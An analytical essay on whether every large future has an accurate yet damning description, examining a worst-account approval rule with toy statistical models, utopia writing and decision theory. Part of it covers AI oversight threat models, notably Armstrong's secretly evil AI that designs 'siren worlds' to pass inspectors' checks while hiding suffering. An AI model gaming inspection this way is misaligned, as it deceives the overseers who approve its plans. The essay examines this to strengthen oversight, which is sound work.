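# Does every complex future admit a damning yet accurate description?

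## How a true description can decide the verdict on a future

In several proposals for keeping advanced AI under human control, an AI system works out a plan, and nothing happens until people have looked at what the plan would bring about and approved it. The plan might be a new staff rota for a hospital or a whole future for humanity, with its own economy, laws and ways of living. A whole future is too large to examine in full. If it holds ten billion people and an account of one person's year takes one minute, hearing everybody's account of a single year would take about 19,000 years without sleep. The evaluator, meaning the person who decides or an AI system standing in for that person, therefore judges a description of the future rather than the future itself, and somebody has to choose what the description includes.

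Whoever chooses which facts to include in a description of a future can settle the verdict on it without lying. Here, a future is rich if it holds so many people, events and practices that no evaluator could hear all of them described. A description is accurate if every statement in it is true, however much it leaves out, and damning if it is accurate and the evaluator rejects the future on hearing it. The questions are whether every rich future, including the very good ones, has a damning description, and what would follow for anyone who wants people to approve futures based on descriptions.

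Accuracy in this sense is a weak requirement, though it is close to one that AI researchers have recommended. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes narrow truthfulness from broad. A narrowly truthful system avoids stating falsehoods. Its reasons for choosing a statement and the listener's reaction don't matter, and it may almost always stay silent. A broadly truthful system also avoids misleading people with true statements. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to be broadly truthful, but they propose enforcing the narrow standard because they find the broad one too vague. A system could therefore meet the enforceable standard in every sentence and still leave its listener badly mistaken.

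Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gives a small example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report, and the calculations support him. If the speaker had settled on those three flips before seeing any result, the chance is 8 in 9. If the speaker picks three heads at random whenever there are at least three, it is about 59%. If the speaker always reports every head, then the other seven flips were tails, and the chance falls to 1 in 17.

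Yudkowsky describes a "clever arguer" who is hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond, and who is forbidden by law to say anything false. With enough signs to choose from, the clever arguer could lead a listener who takes each true statement at face value to believe anything, and a future with ten billion people in it offers many signs.

### Why anyone would want a critic

The reason to have someone hostile describe the future, despite all this, is that the AI system proposing it also chooses what to show, and people can miss what is wrong with it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of task. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. In the hardest kind, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human to notice. For these tasks the paper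 proposes a second AI system that finds the flaw and points it out, an idea it develops into a contest before a human judge, called debate. The second system can help even when the proposal is far too large to show to anyone, because each side reveals only small parts of it. If one side has constructed something with bad consequences, the other can warn the judge without showing most of it.

The idea is still current. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and Hilton, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent working inside an AI company is not sabotaging the company's research. The argument relies on another superhuman system to point out flaws in the agent's output.

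A thought experiment published in 2014 by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong shows how much an evaluator without such help might miss. In it, a superintelligent AI is secretly evil. Its makers have restricted it to designing future worlds, showing them to human inspectors, and supplying instructions for creating each one. If the inspectors approve a world, the instructions run and the world comes to exist exactly as designed. The constraints force the AI to do all of this honestly, leaving it free only to choose which worlds to show.

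Armstrong argues that this freedom is enough. The inspectors judge a future by what he calls inspection criteria, which include their values, the measures they use to summarize what they see, the leads they follow, and any devious plans they form for finding out what is really going on. Even the most devious criteria are far simpler than an entire future, so the AI can treat them as a specification. It designs a world that passes every check, then packs as much suffering as it can into the many places in a large universe that no check reaches. Armstrong named the result a siren world. His own example seems complicated, wrong and rather frightening at first, but an inspector who digs further finds one pattern after another that seems to deepen their understanding of what a good life is, until every doubt turns into further confirmation.

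Armstrong then drops the assumption of an evil designer. If siren worlds are possible, any search through all possible futures for the one that does best on inspection will include them among its candidates. He allows that truly good worlds might outnumber them, since hiding horrors takes extra machinery, but he sees another danger in what he calls marketing worlds. A marketing world results from a search that optimized as hard as possible for seeming good to the inspectors, which takes effort away from being good. It need not conceal any evil. He compares two superintelligences, one with a population of independent, happy people and the other with human-like puppets that it can make do anything or appear to feel anything. An outside observer scores both populations on a scale that both superintelligences know. The puppets will probably score higher, because people in a good world don't constantly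 display their happiness for a possible observer.

Armstrong's remedies restrict the search. One could settle for a merely acceptable world, or compare only the roughly 33 million futures that result from 25 yes-or-no decisions. That is too few to be likely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions switches on an AI trying to pass inspection. A critic instead extends the inspection, by trying to find the hidden suffering with about as much ability as the designer has.

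### The worst-account rule

The critic, a person or AI system, gives the worst account of a future that it can without saying anything false. The advocate gives the best account it can under the same constraint. Suppose the evaluator gives a future 2 out of 10 after hearing the critic and 9 after hearing the advocate. The range from 2 to 9 is the bracket. Under the worst-account rule, a future goes ahead only if the evaluator approves it under every accurate description, including the critic's. (Neither "bracket" nor "worst-account rule" is a standard term.) In symbols, if *a*(*d*) is the evaluator's mark after hearing description *d*, and *t* is the pass mark, the future passes only if the minimum of *a*(*d*) over all accurate descriptions *d* is at least *t*, so the advocate's 9 doesn't affect the outcome.

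This rule is appealing because it counters siren worlds, which depend on inspectors never hearing about the suffering in them. Under the rule, such a world fails as soon as the critic finds the suffering and the evaluator understands it.

A similar method has already been proposed for grading software with AI models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a single model weighing both sides by itself consistently came down on the favourable one, and proposes dividing the work among three roles. An Examiner establishes the facts, an Advocate argues for the highest score those facts support, and a Challenger argues the opposing case before anyone gives a verdict. The Challenger can also invoke mandatory caps. One verified critical resource leak limits the program's robustness score to 2 or below, and the overall score may not exceed any component score of 3 or less, so one true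 and serious finding limits the verdict on the whole program. That seems reasonable for software, since a good program can be free of critical leaks, but it is much harder for a future of ten billion people to be free of anything terrible happening to anybody.

A wide bracket is a warning sign because it means the verdict depends on who wrote the description. Irving and colleagues have a similar test for debates, which is to ask the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement is still reversing that opinion at the end of the debate, the method isn't working.

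In an invented example, eight billion people are alive today and a grave harm such as murder strikes one in ten thousand of them each year, which makes 800,000 victims. An AI system proposes a future of ten billion people in which the same harm strikes one in a million each year, a hundredth of the present rate, which makes 10,000 victims. The critic can still tell 10,000 true stories a year, each about someone with a name and a family. At five minutes a story, they would fill eight hours a day for more than three months, and the critic could tell them all without mentioning the future population of ten billion or the 800,000 victims a year in the present.

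*Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, uses this trick on its readers. It opens with a long run of news stories about cardiologists who performed needless surgery for money, harassed colleagues or hired a hitman, which suggest that something is wrong with the profession. Then Alexander admits that he picked cardiologists more or less at random and knows of no evidence that they behave worse than anyone else. He credits the idea to Alyssa Vance, who gave the name "Chinese robber fallacy" to using a general problem to attack one group when other groups have the problem just as much. Alexander adds that people know better than to generalise from one example, but that even a very large number of examples can still leave a false impression. If one person in a thousand is a robber, a population of a billion contains a million robbers. To judge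 the group, the listener needs the size of the population and a rate to compare with, and the critic in the invented example leaves out both.

### The argument in five steps

Writers on the long-run future raised a similar worry well before anyone proposed a rule like this one. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but he would still find it amazing, disgusting and frightening. Yudkowsky expects a good future to affect people today in the same way, and he says explicitly that it would shock them because it was better, not because it hid a dark secret. He adds that a change being shocking is no evidence that it is good, since most possible changes are for the worse.

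In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks that today's world, described to people of a thousand years ago, could easily sound to most of them like a horrible dystopia, although it is probably much better than theirs. Detailed accounts of good futures, in his view, tend to sound dull (no conflict), homogeneous (one way of life for everybody) and alien. One of his examples is a summary of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community with a four-hour working day and ample time for music and chess. Each sentence sounds to him like an improvement for most people, yet he pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. He also surveyed several hundred people on a set of utopias, some from books and some of his own, and none reached an average of 4 on a five-point scale. The survey was informal, and an average below 4 does not mean that people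 rejected the utopias. But these descriptions were meant to appeal to people, and a critic's description, meant to put them off, would probably score lower.

Neither writer includes an adversary who chooses the facts or a rule that lets the adversary's account decide the verdict. No single text seems to state the whole worry, but it can be assembled from these parts as follows.

1. Every rich future contains many true negatives: people who come to harm, things that vanish, customs that would repel the evaluator.
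2. A skilled critic can select enough of them to bring about rejection.
3. The worst-account rule requires the evaluator's approval even under that selection.
4. So, under the rule, the evaluator rejects every proposed change.
5. The present needs no approval, so it continues.

Step 1 is hard to dispute for any future that is large and imperfect, and step 3 only restates the rule. Step 5 depends on exempting the present from the rule. In the invented example, the critic could tell 800,000 true stories against the present, so without the exemption it would fail too, leaving nothing to choose. The exemption makes the rule favour the present, as vetoes generally favour whatever is already in place. Most of the dispute is over step 2, which can mean three quite different things.

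The claim that every complex future admits a damning yet accurate description may mean that *some* evaluator would reject each such future. This is close to certain, since among billions of people somebody will object to almost anything. Such an objection threatens a proposed future only where many evaluators each hold a veto.

Or it may mean that *this* evaluator, the one whose verdict counts, would reject the future right after hearing the critic, before anyone has replied. That is a psychological claim that experiments can test. Taken literally, the worst-account rule would then reject the future, because it requires a future to be acceptable under every accurate description, including the critic's account on its own.

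The most demanding version is that this evaluator would still reject the future after the advocate has supplied the figures of ten billion and 800,000, and after the evaluator has asked questions and perhaps slept on it. If critics could get this result for every rich future, giving the advocate a turn would not fix the procedure. But a rejection that survives all this is also harder to dismiss as a mistake. The evaluator may care about something that the two counts of victims leave out, or the stories may still be swaying the evaluator despite the correction, and it can be difficult to tell which from the outside.

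## The case that any rich future can be truthfully condemned

Step 2 of the argument is that a skilled critic can find enough negative facts about any rich future to get it rejected. In its strongest form, the claim applies even to a future that is good on average and in nearly all of its parts, provided it is large enough, because a larger future has worse extremes. The critic only has time to mention a few things, but a few are enough if the evaluator takes them as typical.

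This is a claim about numbers as much as about psychology, and a small model shows how far the numbers support it. (The model is a made-up simplification, not a published result, and its figures are approximate.)

### The worst five features

Suppose a future has *N* features, such as individual lives, customs and institutions. Each feature has a value to the evaluator, and zero is the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean *m* and a standard deviation of 1. The critic knows every value and names the five worst features. The trusting evaluator averages those five values, assumes the rest of the future is similar, and rejects the future if the average is below zero.

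Let *m* be 1, so that about 84% of the features are good. If the future has 100 features, the worst five average about −1.0. With 10,000 features they average about −2.5, and with a million about −3.6. The trusting evaluator rejects all three futures, and rejects the largest most firmly, although the average over all features is 1 in each.

The worst five features get worse slowly as the number of features grows. Going from 100 features to 10,000 lowers their average by 1.5 points, going on to a million lowers it by another 1.1, and a further hundredfold increase would lower it by only about 0.9. This is because, on a bell curve, the share of features more than *x* standard deviations below the mean shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−*x*²/2), so about *N* × e^(−*x*²/2) of *N* features lie beyond *x*. The critic needs five such features, and setting that expression equal to 5 gives *x* =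 √(2 ln(*N*/5)).

For the three sizes above, the formula puts the worst five 2.4, 3.9 and 4.9 standard deviations below the mean, while the true figures are about 2.0, 3.5 and 4.6. The formula's estimates are too high because it leaves out a second factor that thins the tail, but they grow at about the right rate. Each time *N* is multiplied by 100, the logarithm rises by the same amount, but because of the square root, the worst five move away from the mean by less than they did the time before.

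Statisticians know the trusting evaluator's mistake well. *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) considers someone who has many noisy measurements and wants to know the true values behind the largest few. Taking those few at face value will probably mislead, because the largest measurements tend to overestimate the true values. The critic's selection misleads in a slightly different way. The five values are exactly as bad as the critic says, but the evaluator wrongly assumes that the features nobody mentioned are just as bad on average.

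*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) proves a closely related result about research. A biased reporter has *N* results on a new algorithm that is no improvement, and publishes only one of them. If α is the chance that a single result looks like a significant improvement by luck, the chance that at least one of the *N* results does is 1 − (1 − α)^*N*. With the usual α of 5% and 100 results, this is more than 99%. The reporter can mislead readers without falsifying anything, as long as they don't know about the other 99 results.

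### When no damning selection exists

So far the model supports the claim, but only because *m* was 1. The table gives the number of features a future needs before its five worst features average less than zero.

| Mean value of a feature (*m*) | Share of features below zero | Features needed for a damning selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | about 15 |
| 2 | 2.3% | about 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | about 1,600 |
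| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | about 70,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 7 million |

In every row, the critic succeeds once the future contains only about two features below zero, because the next worst are just above it. But a future with a mean of 5 and only a million features has no damning selection of five, except by an unlucky draw. The claim that any rich future can be truthfully condemned is therefore false, even in a model that gives the critic perfect knowledge and a gullible listener. Whether the critic succeeds depends on how large the future is relative to how good it is. Ten billion lives would be more than enough to damn a future with a mean of 5, if each life counted as a separate feature and the bell curve still held for the very worst lives.

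The second condition is a strong assumption. The critic draws only on the extreme tail of the distribution, where a small change in shape matters a great deal. If the values instead follow a double exponential distribution, with the same mean of 5 and standard deviation of 1 but a thicker tail, the critic needs only about 5,000 features rather than 7 million. If no feature has a value below 0.5, any five features must average at least 0.5. That is above the threshold, so the critic fails however many features the future has.

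Independence also matters, because the features of a real society share causes, so a million of them may amount to far fewer separate draws. For instance, if one honest and competent police force protects everybody, a low risk of murder in one town goes along with a low risk in the next, and the critic has fewer chances of finding a town where things went wrong.

The result also depends on how the evaluator combines the five values. A weakness of averaging is that the critic does best by naming only the worst feature. In the future with 10,000 features and a mean of 1, that feature has a value of about −2.9, and naming the next four weakens the attack by raising the average to −2.5.

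An evaluator who adds instead, and who has some idea of how much good the future contains, is far harder to move. The worst five features sum to about −13, against a total for the whole future of about 10,000. If the critic had time to name every negative feature, all 1,590 or so, they would sum to about −830, and the remaining features to about +10,830. (An evaluator who adds up only what somebody has named gets no such protection, since five values with a negative average also have a negative sum.)

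Some evaluators reject any future that contains even one feature worse than some limit. If each feature has a probability *p* of being that bad, the chance that at least one of them is that bad is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same expression as for the biased reporter. With *p* at one in a million and ten million features, the chance of rejection is 99.995%. To bring it below 5%, the future's designers would have to reduce *p* to about one in 200 million. For these evaluators, the claim that any rich future can be truthfully condemned is close to literally true, because good features can't make up for a bad one.

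Because of these facts, the worst-account rule would favour some kinds of future over others for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. Suppose two futures are equally good on average, with a mean of 3 across their features. One is the size of a village, with 100 features, and its worst five average about 1.0, so it passes. The other has a million features, and its worst five average −1.6, so it fails. The larger future could also pass if its parts were more alike, since halving the standard deviation would raise the average of its worst five to about 0.7. An AI system trying to get its proposals past the critic would thus have a reason to propose small futures in which everyone lives in much the same way.

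### What the advocate can do with the same future

The bell curve is symmetrical, so the advocate can do the reverse of anything the critic can do in this model. For a future with 10,000 features and a mean of 1, the best five average about 4.5, which makes the bracket −2.5 to 4.5. If the mean is −1, 84% of the features are bad and the bracket is −4.5 to 2.5. In both cases the evaluator would reject the future after hearing the critic and approve it after hearing the advocate.

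A trusting evaluator will also approve much worse futures. If the mean is −3, all but about 13 of the 10,000 features are bad, but the best five still average 0.5, which is enough for approval. With 10,000 features, the bracket contains zero for every mean between −3.5 and 3.5, and with a million features that range widens to −4.6 to 4.6. An evaluator who checks only whether the bracket lies above or below a fixed threshold will usually find that the future could be on either side.

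In the model, every large future has a wide bracket, whether it is good or bad, so a wide bracket is less of a warning sign than it seemed. The width is about 7 points with 10,000 features and about 9 with a million, regardless of the mean. Only the bracket's position indicates quality. The good future above has a bracket 2 points higher at both ends than the bad one, but an evaluator with a single threshold at zero ignores that difference.

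The symmetry may make the advocate's position look stronger than it is, though, because it assumes that good features are as easy to convey as bad ones. People who have tried to describe very good futures have mostly found that the good features are harder to convey.

### Futures with nothing terrible in them

The floor looks like the best defence against the critic, because the five worst features of a future without murder, hunger or disease might be quite mild. But the values in the model are values to the evaluator, so the floor would have to hold for everything the evaluator might dislike hearing about, even if it hurts nobody.

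A damning description could also cover what the future lacks. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that utopia is a narrow target which humanity could easily miss, a view that *Liberalism Forever* (2026) places within a growing literature on what would make the far future go well. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* similarly argues that, on most moral views, today's world already involves a catastrophic loss of value compared with what people could have created. It adds that even a society where everybody is extremely rich and well informed could lose much of its potential value in subtle ways. For example, an ideal society might have a small number of people with very high wellbeing, or a very large number of people. Whichever a future has, a critic could, without naming any victim, truthfully tell an evaluator who prefers the other that an enormous amount of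 value is missing.

Utopian writers have tried to provide the floor for centuries, and George Orwell thought that they had all failed. In *Can Socialists Be Happy?* (1943), published in *Tribune* under the name John Freeman, he calls favourable utopias "invariably unappetising". H. G. Wells imagined a future without war, poverty, dirt, disease or overwork. Orwell says that everybody wants to abolish those things, but hardly anybody wants to live in Wells's world.

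Orwell's explanation is that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only by contrast. The Cratchits, the poor family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, are convincingly happy at their Christmas dinner because for once they have enough to eat. In a utopia, where no one goes hungry, the same dinner would lose its point. Orwell compares the creators of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

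Orwell also gives examples of writers who condemn much better than they praise. He thinks Jonathan Swift's attack on human society in *Gulliver's Travels* is probably the most devastating ever written, but he finds the Houyhnhnms, the wise horses Swift admires, dreary. Preachers can terrify a congregation with a detailed account of Hell, then fall back on words like "ecstasy" when they describe Heaven. If this pattern is general, a critic has an advantage over an equally skilled advocate given the same amount of time. However, Orwell's evidence is literary, and he chose the books himself. Novelists also have to keep readers interested, unlike people writing an official summary of a proposed future.

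Karnofsky gives reasons besides contrast for why utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull, he suggests, partly because friendship depends on conflict more than people notice. Humour is often at somebody's expense, and people bond by getting through difficulties together. Utopias sound homogeneous because a concrete description has to choose particular activities, and any one way of life appeals to only a small fraction of people. When a listener imagines everybody living that way, it sounds totalitarian. The listener is treating one typical day as everyone's, which is close to the trusting evaluator's mistake. Utopias sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, and a less detailed fictional world feels as though something is missing.

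If Karnofsky is right, a critic can easily find something to say against a future. The critic can tell sad stories from a future with rivalry and failure, or point out that a future without them sounds dull. It is less clear that dullness alone would make an evaluator reject a future without hunger.

*Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel, is Karnofsky's main example of how easily a writer can turn a utopia into a dystopia. Its society has wealth, peace and advanced technology, and many of its characters loudly insist that it is wonderful. They talk with horror about having to wait for something they wanted, and a visitor from outside ends up demanding the right to be unhappy, including the right to catch typhoid. Karnofsky thinks making this society sound bad was easier than it seems, because a detailed description of a future already makes people worry about dullness and sameness,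 and Huxley only had to amplify that worry. But the book doesn't show that a *good* future can sound that bad, because in the novel the state engineers and raises all the children, and romantic choice has disappeared. Many people would reject such a society on reflection, however favourably it was described.

The present is a better test case, if one accepts that it is an improvement on the past. Karnofsky makes the point about sex in *Visualizing Utopia*, the follow-up to his first essay. Many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, and a critic could have truthfully told readers this in 1932 while leaving out that people who want to be monogamous generally face no pressure to stop. A reader commenting on *What if AI development goes well?*, a defence of thinking about ideal institutions for governing AI, imagines explaining the modern West to a subject of a medieval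 European monarchy. The listener would hear that no divinely ordained ruler keeps order and that peasants, including women, do intellectual work. The whole economy would also depend on usury, so the listener would wonder how it had avoided floods, plagues and famines sent by God. Every item is roughly accurate, and people today are proud of several of them.

The listener's horror in this case comes from values that most people have since given up, and today's evaluators may also be relying on values that people will later give up. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* points out that many of the ideal societies of earlier thinkers, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, now look dystopian. It predicts that any utopia designed today will look abhorrent to more enlightened descendants. If so, an evaluator's revulsion or approval is poor evidence of how good a future is.

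Yudkowsky reports trying something like this on himself in *Eutopia is Scary*. His earlier proposals for a good future had been sober and safe, with everything voluntary and the exits clearly marked. For a story, he built a world from ideas that were arguably good but offended him. He had always admired science as public knowledge, so this world has no textbooks, and talking about science in public is as rude as giving away the end of a film. He had expected to feel out of place there, but he found the world so seductive that he had to work to resist it, and he began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be a good idea.

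Before Yudkowsky wrote about that world, a list of its features would have seemed damning to him, but apparently not afterwards. He may have come to understand it better. But the inspectors of Armstrong's siren world also go from doubtful to enthusiastic the longer they look, and Yudkowsky treats the attraction of his imagined world as a hazard. As its author, he could also fill in the missing details however he liked.

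### Whether the fault lies in the describing

Karnofsky thinks utopias are hard to describe for structural reasons, and that we can infer little from this about whether anybody could build one. His survey offers some support. Several single properties, including "no one goes hungry" and the absence of violent conflict, scored 4.5 or higher, well above any complete utopia. People like the parts more than the whole, much as Orwell said of Wells. This is probably because somebody who hears only that nobody goes hungry can fill in the rest from their own life.

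Karnofsky's follow-up essay uses this by setting out a range of utopias instead of one. The most conservative is a world exactly like the present but without cancer, which is hard to object to but not very exciting. In the most radical, everybody is in a state of maximum pleasure all the time, which many people regard as a dystopia. In a world between these two, nobody needs to work for food or medical care, and many people make elaborate art and games. One "song" is a simulation in which the listener lives through fifty years of somebody's life, including a marriage and a divorce, before walking into a bar where the right music is playing. Karnofsky deliberately leaves inequality, jealousy and failed careers in this world so that it resembles life as people know it, but a critic would pick out those same features.

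The version he finds most satisfying is a waiting room with doors to four such worlds. People choose a door and how they will be able to reconsider. Some may decide to forget the waiting room for ten years, during which the people who remember it can't reliably convince them that it exists. A critic could accurately report that this society contains people who don't know they are free to leave and can't reliably be convinced of it, without mentioning that they asked for this.

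The reply therefore does not refute step 2. If good futures are hard to describe well, an evaluator who has only descriptions will tend to underrate them, and a critic can make that worse. But the reply does undermine the inference from "every description of utopia puts people off" to "no utopia would be good". The philosopher Toby Ord offers a separate argument against that inference, one that needs no description of a society, in a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in *What if AI development goes well?* He starts from the best moments that people have already had. These moments fade quickly, but they show that life can be far better than it usually is, and Ord knows of nothing in principle that would stop humanity from learning to sustain them. He adds that this might require changes in human psychology, which should be approached with caution. A critic would certainly mention those changes,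 so a profoundly good future may well be possible and still have a damning description.

Karnofsky writes that much about the modern world would horrify somebody from 300 years ago, but that a person who lived through all 300 years might feel all right about it. He considers it entirely justified to resist a very different world that one hasn't reached gradually, and he thinks making many separate decisions over time is a much better way to choose a future than arguing over imagined ones. Approving a whole future from a description is nearly the opposite of that approach.

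Karnofsky's survey is the only quantitative evidence here, and it is easy to read too much into it. The description that scored best was a world organised around freedom, where people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. Karnofsky had not expected this, since his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A government-focused utopia that he wrote himself scored horribly. *What if AI development goes well?* takes the result as a sign that people dislike utopias which leave no room for different ways of life. That may be right, but the winning description also promises that everybody can afford whatever they want and has strong friendships, so freedom may not fully explain its score.

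More importantly for step 2, the survey tested only an advocate's description, so we can't tell from it how far a critic's description would have lowered the scores. A direct test would give one group the existing description of the freedom-based utopia and another group a hostile but accurate description of the same world. The critic could take most of the material from that world's own rules. Because people can sell anything and parents choose what their children learn, it is legal to sell a kidney, and a family may teach its children nothing but its own creed.

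## Why a veto for the worst true account keeps the present in place

In the model above, some futures survive the critic because they are small, uniform or extremely good. When a future doesn't survive, the evaluator keeps the present under either of two versions of the rule. The absolute version, which is the worst-account rule already described, sets a fixed bar. Under the comparative version, the evaluator adopts a change only if it looks better than the present under every accurate description.

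The absolute version doesn't depend on how bad the present is. In the invented example, the proposed future is far safer than the present but still gives the critic 10,000 true murder stories a year. Cutting the murder rate another hundredfold would leave 100, still enough to fill a working day. An evaluator who can't approve a future after a day of murder stories would reject both futures. The present would do far worse on this test, but the evaluator doesn't apply it to the present.

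The exemption protects whichever world already exists. If people were already living in the safer future and somebody proposed a return to the present, the evaluator would hear about the 800,000 victims and refuse. The world still changes if the evaluator refuses every proposal, because populations age, the climate warms and institutions decay or improve. The exemption also covers whatever happens without an approved plan, since nobody has to describe that to the evaluator either.

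The comparative version seems fairer because the evaluator also looks at the present. Suppose a society has only two accurate descriptions, one of its health and income and one of its neighbourhoods and customs, and the evaluator scores it out of 10 under each. The present scores 5 on both. The alternative is much richer but a little lonelier, so it scores 9 on the first and 4 on the second. The evaluator refuses the change because the alternative scores worse under the second description, even though the society would gain four points and lose one.

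Now suppose that people already live in the richer society, and somebody proposes a move to (5, 5). Under the description of health and income, the score would fall from 9 to 5, so the evaluator refuses this change too. The evaluator therefore keeps whichever of the two societies comes first.

Not every cautious rule has this result. The table shows what happens from each starting point under four rules.

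| Rule | Start at (5, 5), offered (9, 4) | Start at (9, 4), offered (5, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute version, with the bar at 6 | Stay | Stay |
| Comparative version | Stay | Stay |
| Choose the higher worst score | Stay | Move |
| Choose the higher average score | Move | Stay |

An evaluator who chooses the higher worst score is very cautious, but ends up at (5, 5) from either starting point. One who chooses the higher average ends up at (9, 4). The outcome depends on where people start only under the absolute and comparative versions.

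### How the number of descriptions matters

The comparative version becomes stricter as the number of descriptions grows. If a change looks better than the present under each description with probability *p*, and the descriptions are independent, it looks better under all *k* of them with probability *p*^*k*. Even a change with *p* = 0.9 has a probability of 0.12 of looking better under all 20 descriptions, and 0.005 under all 50. To have an even chance with 50 descriptions, it would need a *p* of about 0.986.

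Real descriptions are not independent, because they all concern the same two societies and the same evaluator hears them. A change that ends hunger, for instance, will improve accounts of childhood, health and old age at once. Suppose the 20 descriptions fall into four groups of five, and the evaluator reacts the same way to every description in a group. The change then must pass only four independent tests, and its chance of passing them all rises from 12% to 66%.

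Changes also differ in how good they are. Suppose *p* is 0.99 for half of all proposed changes and 0.81 for the other half, so the average is still 0.9. About 42% of changes would then pass 20 descriptions, nearly all of them from the better half. With a modest number of descriptions, the comparative version is therefore useful for separating robust improvements from doubtful ones.

However, a critic searches for the most damaging description rather than picking 20 at random, so a change's chance of passing depends on how many independent descriptions it has. With 500, even a change with a *p* of 0.99 passes less than 1% of the time. A rich future probably has far more than 500 descriptions, though nobody knows how many of them are independent.

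### Whether staying put can be rational

Economists have studied people who make decisions in much the same way as an evaluator using the comparative version. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, begins with the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. In Bewley's theory, a person facing uncertainty has a set Π of probability distributions in mind rather than a single one. The person prefers option *x* to option *y* if and only if *x* has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set, or E_π[*x*] > E_π[*y*] for all π in Π.

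Many pairs of options are then incomparable, since neither beats the other under every distribution. Bewley adds an "inertia assumption" that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

For example, suppose a new policy would gain 6 points if it works and lose 4 if it fails, and a person thinks its chance of working is between 30% and 70%. Its expected value is then between −1 and +3, and because it could be negative, the person doesn't adopt the policy. For somebody who already has the policy, giving it up has an expected value between −3 and +1, so that person doesn't change either. The wider the range of probabilities, the more often people will stay where they are.

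Bewley argues that this behaviour is rational, but not that rationality requires it. Choosing an option that is incomparable with the status quo would be equally rational, so inertia is an extra assumption.

Inertia also prevents a series of swaps from leaving someone worse off. Somebody who swaps freely between incomparable options could go from (5, 5) to (9, 4), which looks better on health and income, and then to (4.9, 4.9), which looks better than (9, 4) on neighbourhoods, but is worse than (5, 5) under both descriptions. A trader could exploit this repeatedly, which economists call a money pump. Inertia blocks both swaps, although choosing the higher average would also prevent the loss.

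*Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) generalizes standard choice theory to allow for a pull towards the status quo. In its model, a person without a starting point combines several criteria into one score and chooses the option with the highest score. A person with a starting point first discards every option that is worse than the starting point on any criterion, then chooses the remaining option with the highest combined score, or stays put if none remains.

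In this model, the starting point can also change which alternative people choose. Suppose the options are (5, 5), (9, 4) and (6, 6), and the combined score is the sum. Without a starting point, a person chooses (9, 4), for a total of 13. Starting from (5, 5), they discard (9, 4) and move to (6, 6), for a total of only 12. A later paper, *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013), describes a more general process in which people maximise utility under psychological constraints that come from what they already have.

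Somebody who has moved to (6, 6) may treat it as the new starting point. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) consider this natural when people make a series of choices, and Bewley's theory often works this way too. Every later proposal would then have to be at least as good as (6, 6) on both criteria. The comparative version permits some progress, but whoever decides the order of the proposals can influence the outcome. From (5, 5), the evaluator would accept whichever of (6, 8) and (8, 6) was proposed first, and would then refuse to exchange it for the other.

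These theories make the comparative version look more reasonable, but the analogy with Bewley's theory is imperfect. Each probability distribution in Bewley's set is a belief about what might happen that the person can't rule out. A critic's description may leave the evaluator with a belief that no informed person would hold, such as that murder is more common in the safer future than it is today. It makes more sense to refuse a change because it would be bad under a belief one can't rule out than because it would be bad under a mistaken belief.

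### Discarding the descriptions that mislead

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to treat these two cases differently. Economists usually judge what is good for people by what they choose, but people may choose differently depending on how the options are presented or which one is labeled the "status quo". Bernheim and Rangel call these features ancillary conditions, and other economists call them frames. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if, under any frame, they never choose *y* when *x* is available.

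This relation never forms a cycle, however inconsistent the person is, and no other criterion that always respects people's choices draws finer distinctions. But the more frames it takes into account, the fewer distinctions it can draw. Bernheim and Rangel note that if every conceivable situation counted, inconsistencies might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". An evaluator who hears every accurate description of a rich future is close to that extreme.

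Suppose the evaluator chooses the present after hearing the critic and the change after hearing the advocate. On Bernheim and Rangel's account, neither option is an unambiguous improvement on the other, and economists should accept that ambiguity rather than conclude that the present should win. As in Bewley's theory, requiring unanimity favours the present only if we also assume that people should stay there whenever there is no unanimous verdict.

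To reduce the ambiguity, Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices that people make when they have misunderstood their options. People may, for instance, notice only a few of the options or forecast the consequences wrongly. In one of their examples, a man chooses one option when he hears both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, his choice after the spoken description is the better guide. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by traffic from the right, a choice that doesn't show they wanted to be hit.

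The same approach could apply to damning descriptions. After the critic has spoken, somebody could ask the evaluator roughly how many murders a year there are in each society. If the evaluator thinks the proposed future has the higher rate, that is independent evidence of a misunderstanding, and the verdict could be set aside. If the evaluator knows both rates and still rejects the future, the test shows no misunderstanding, so the rejection should count.

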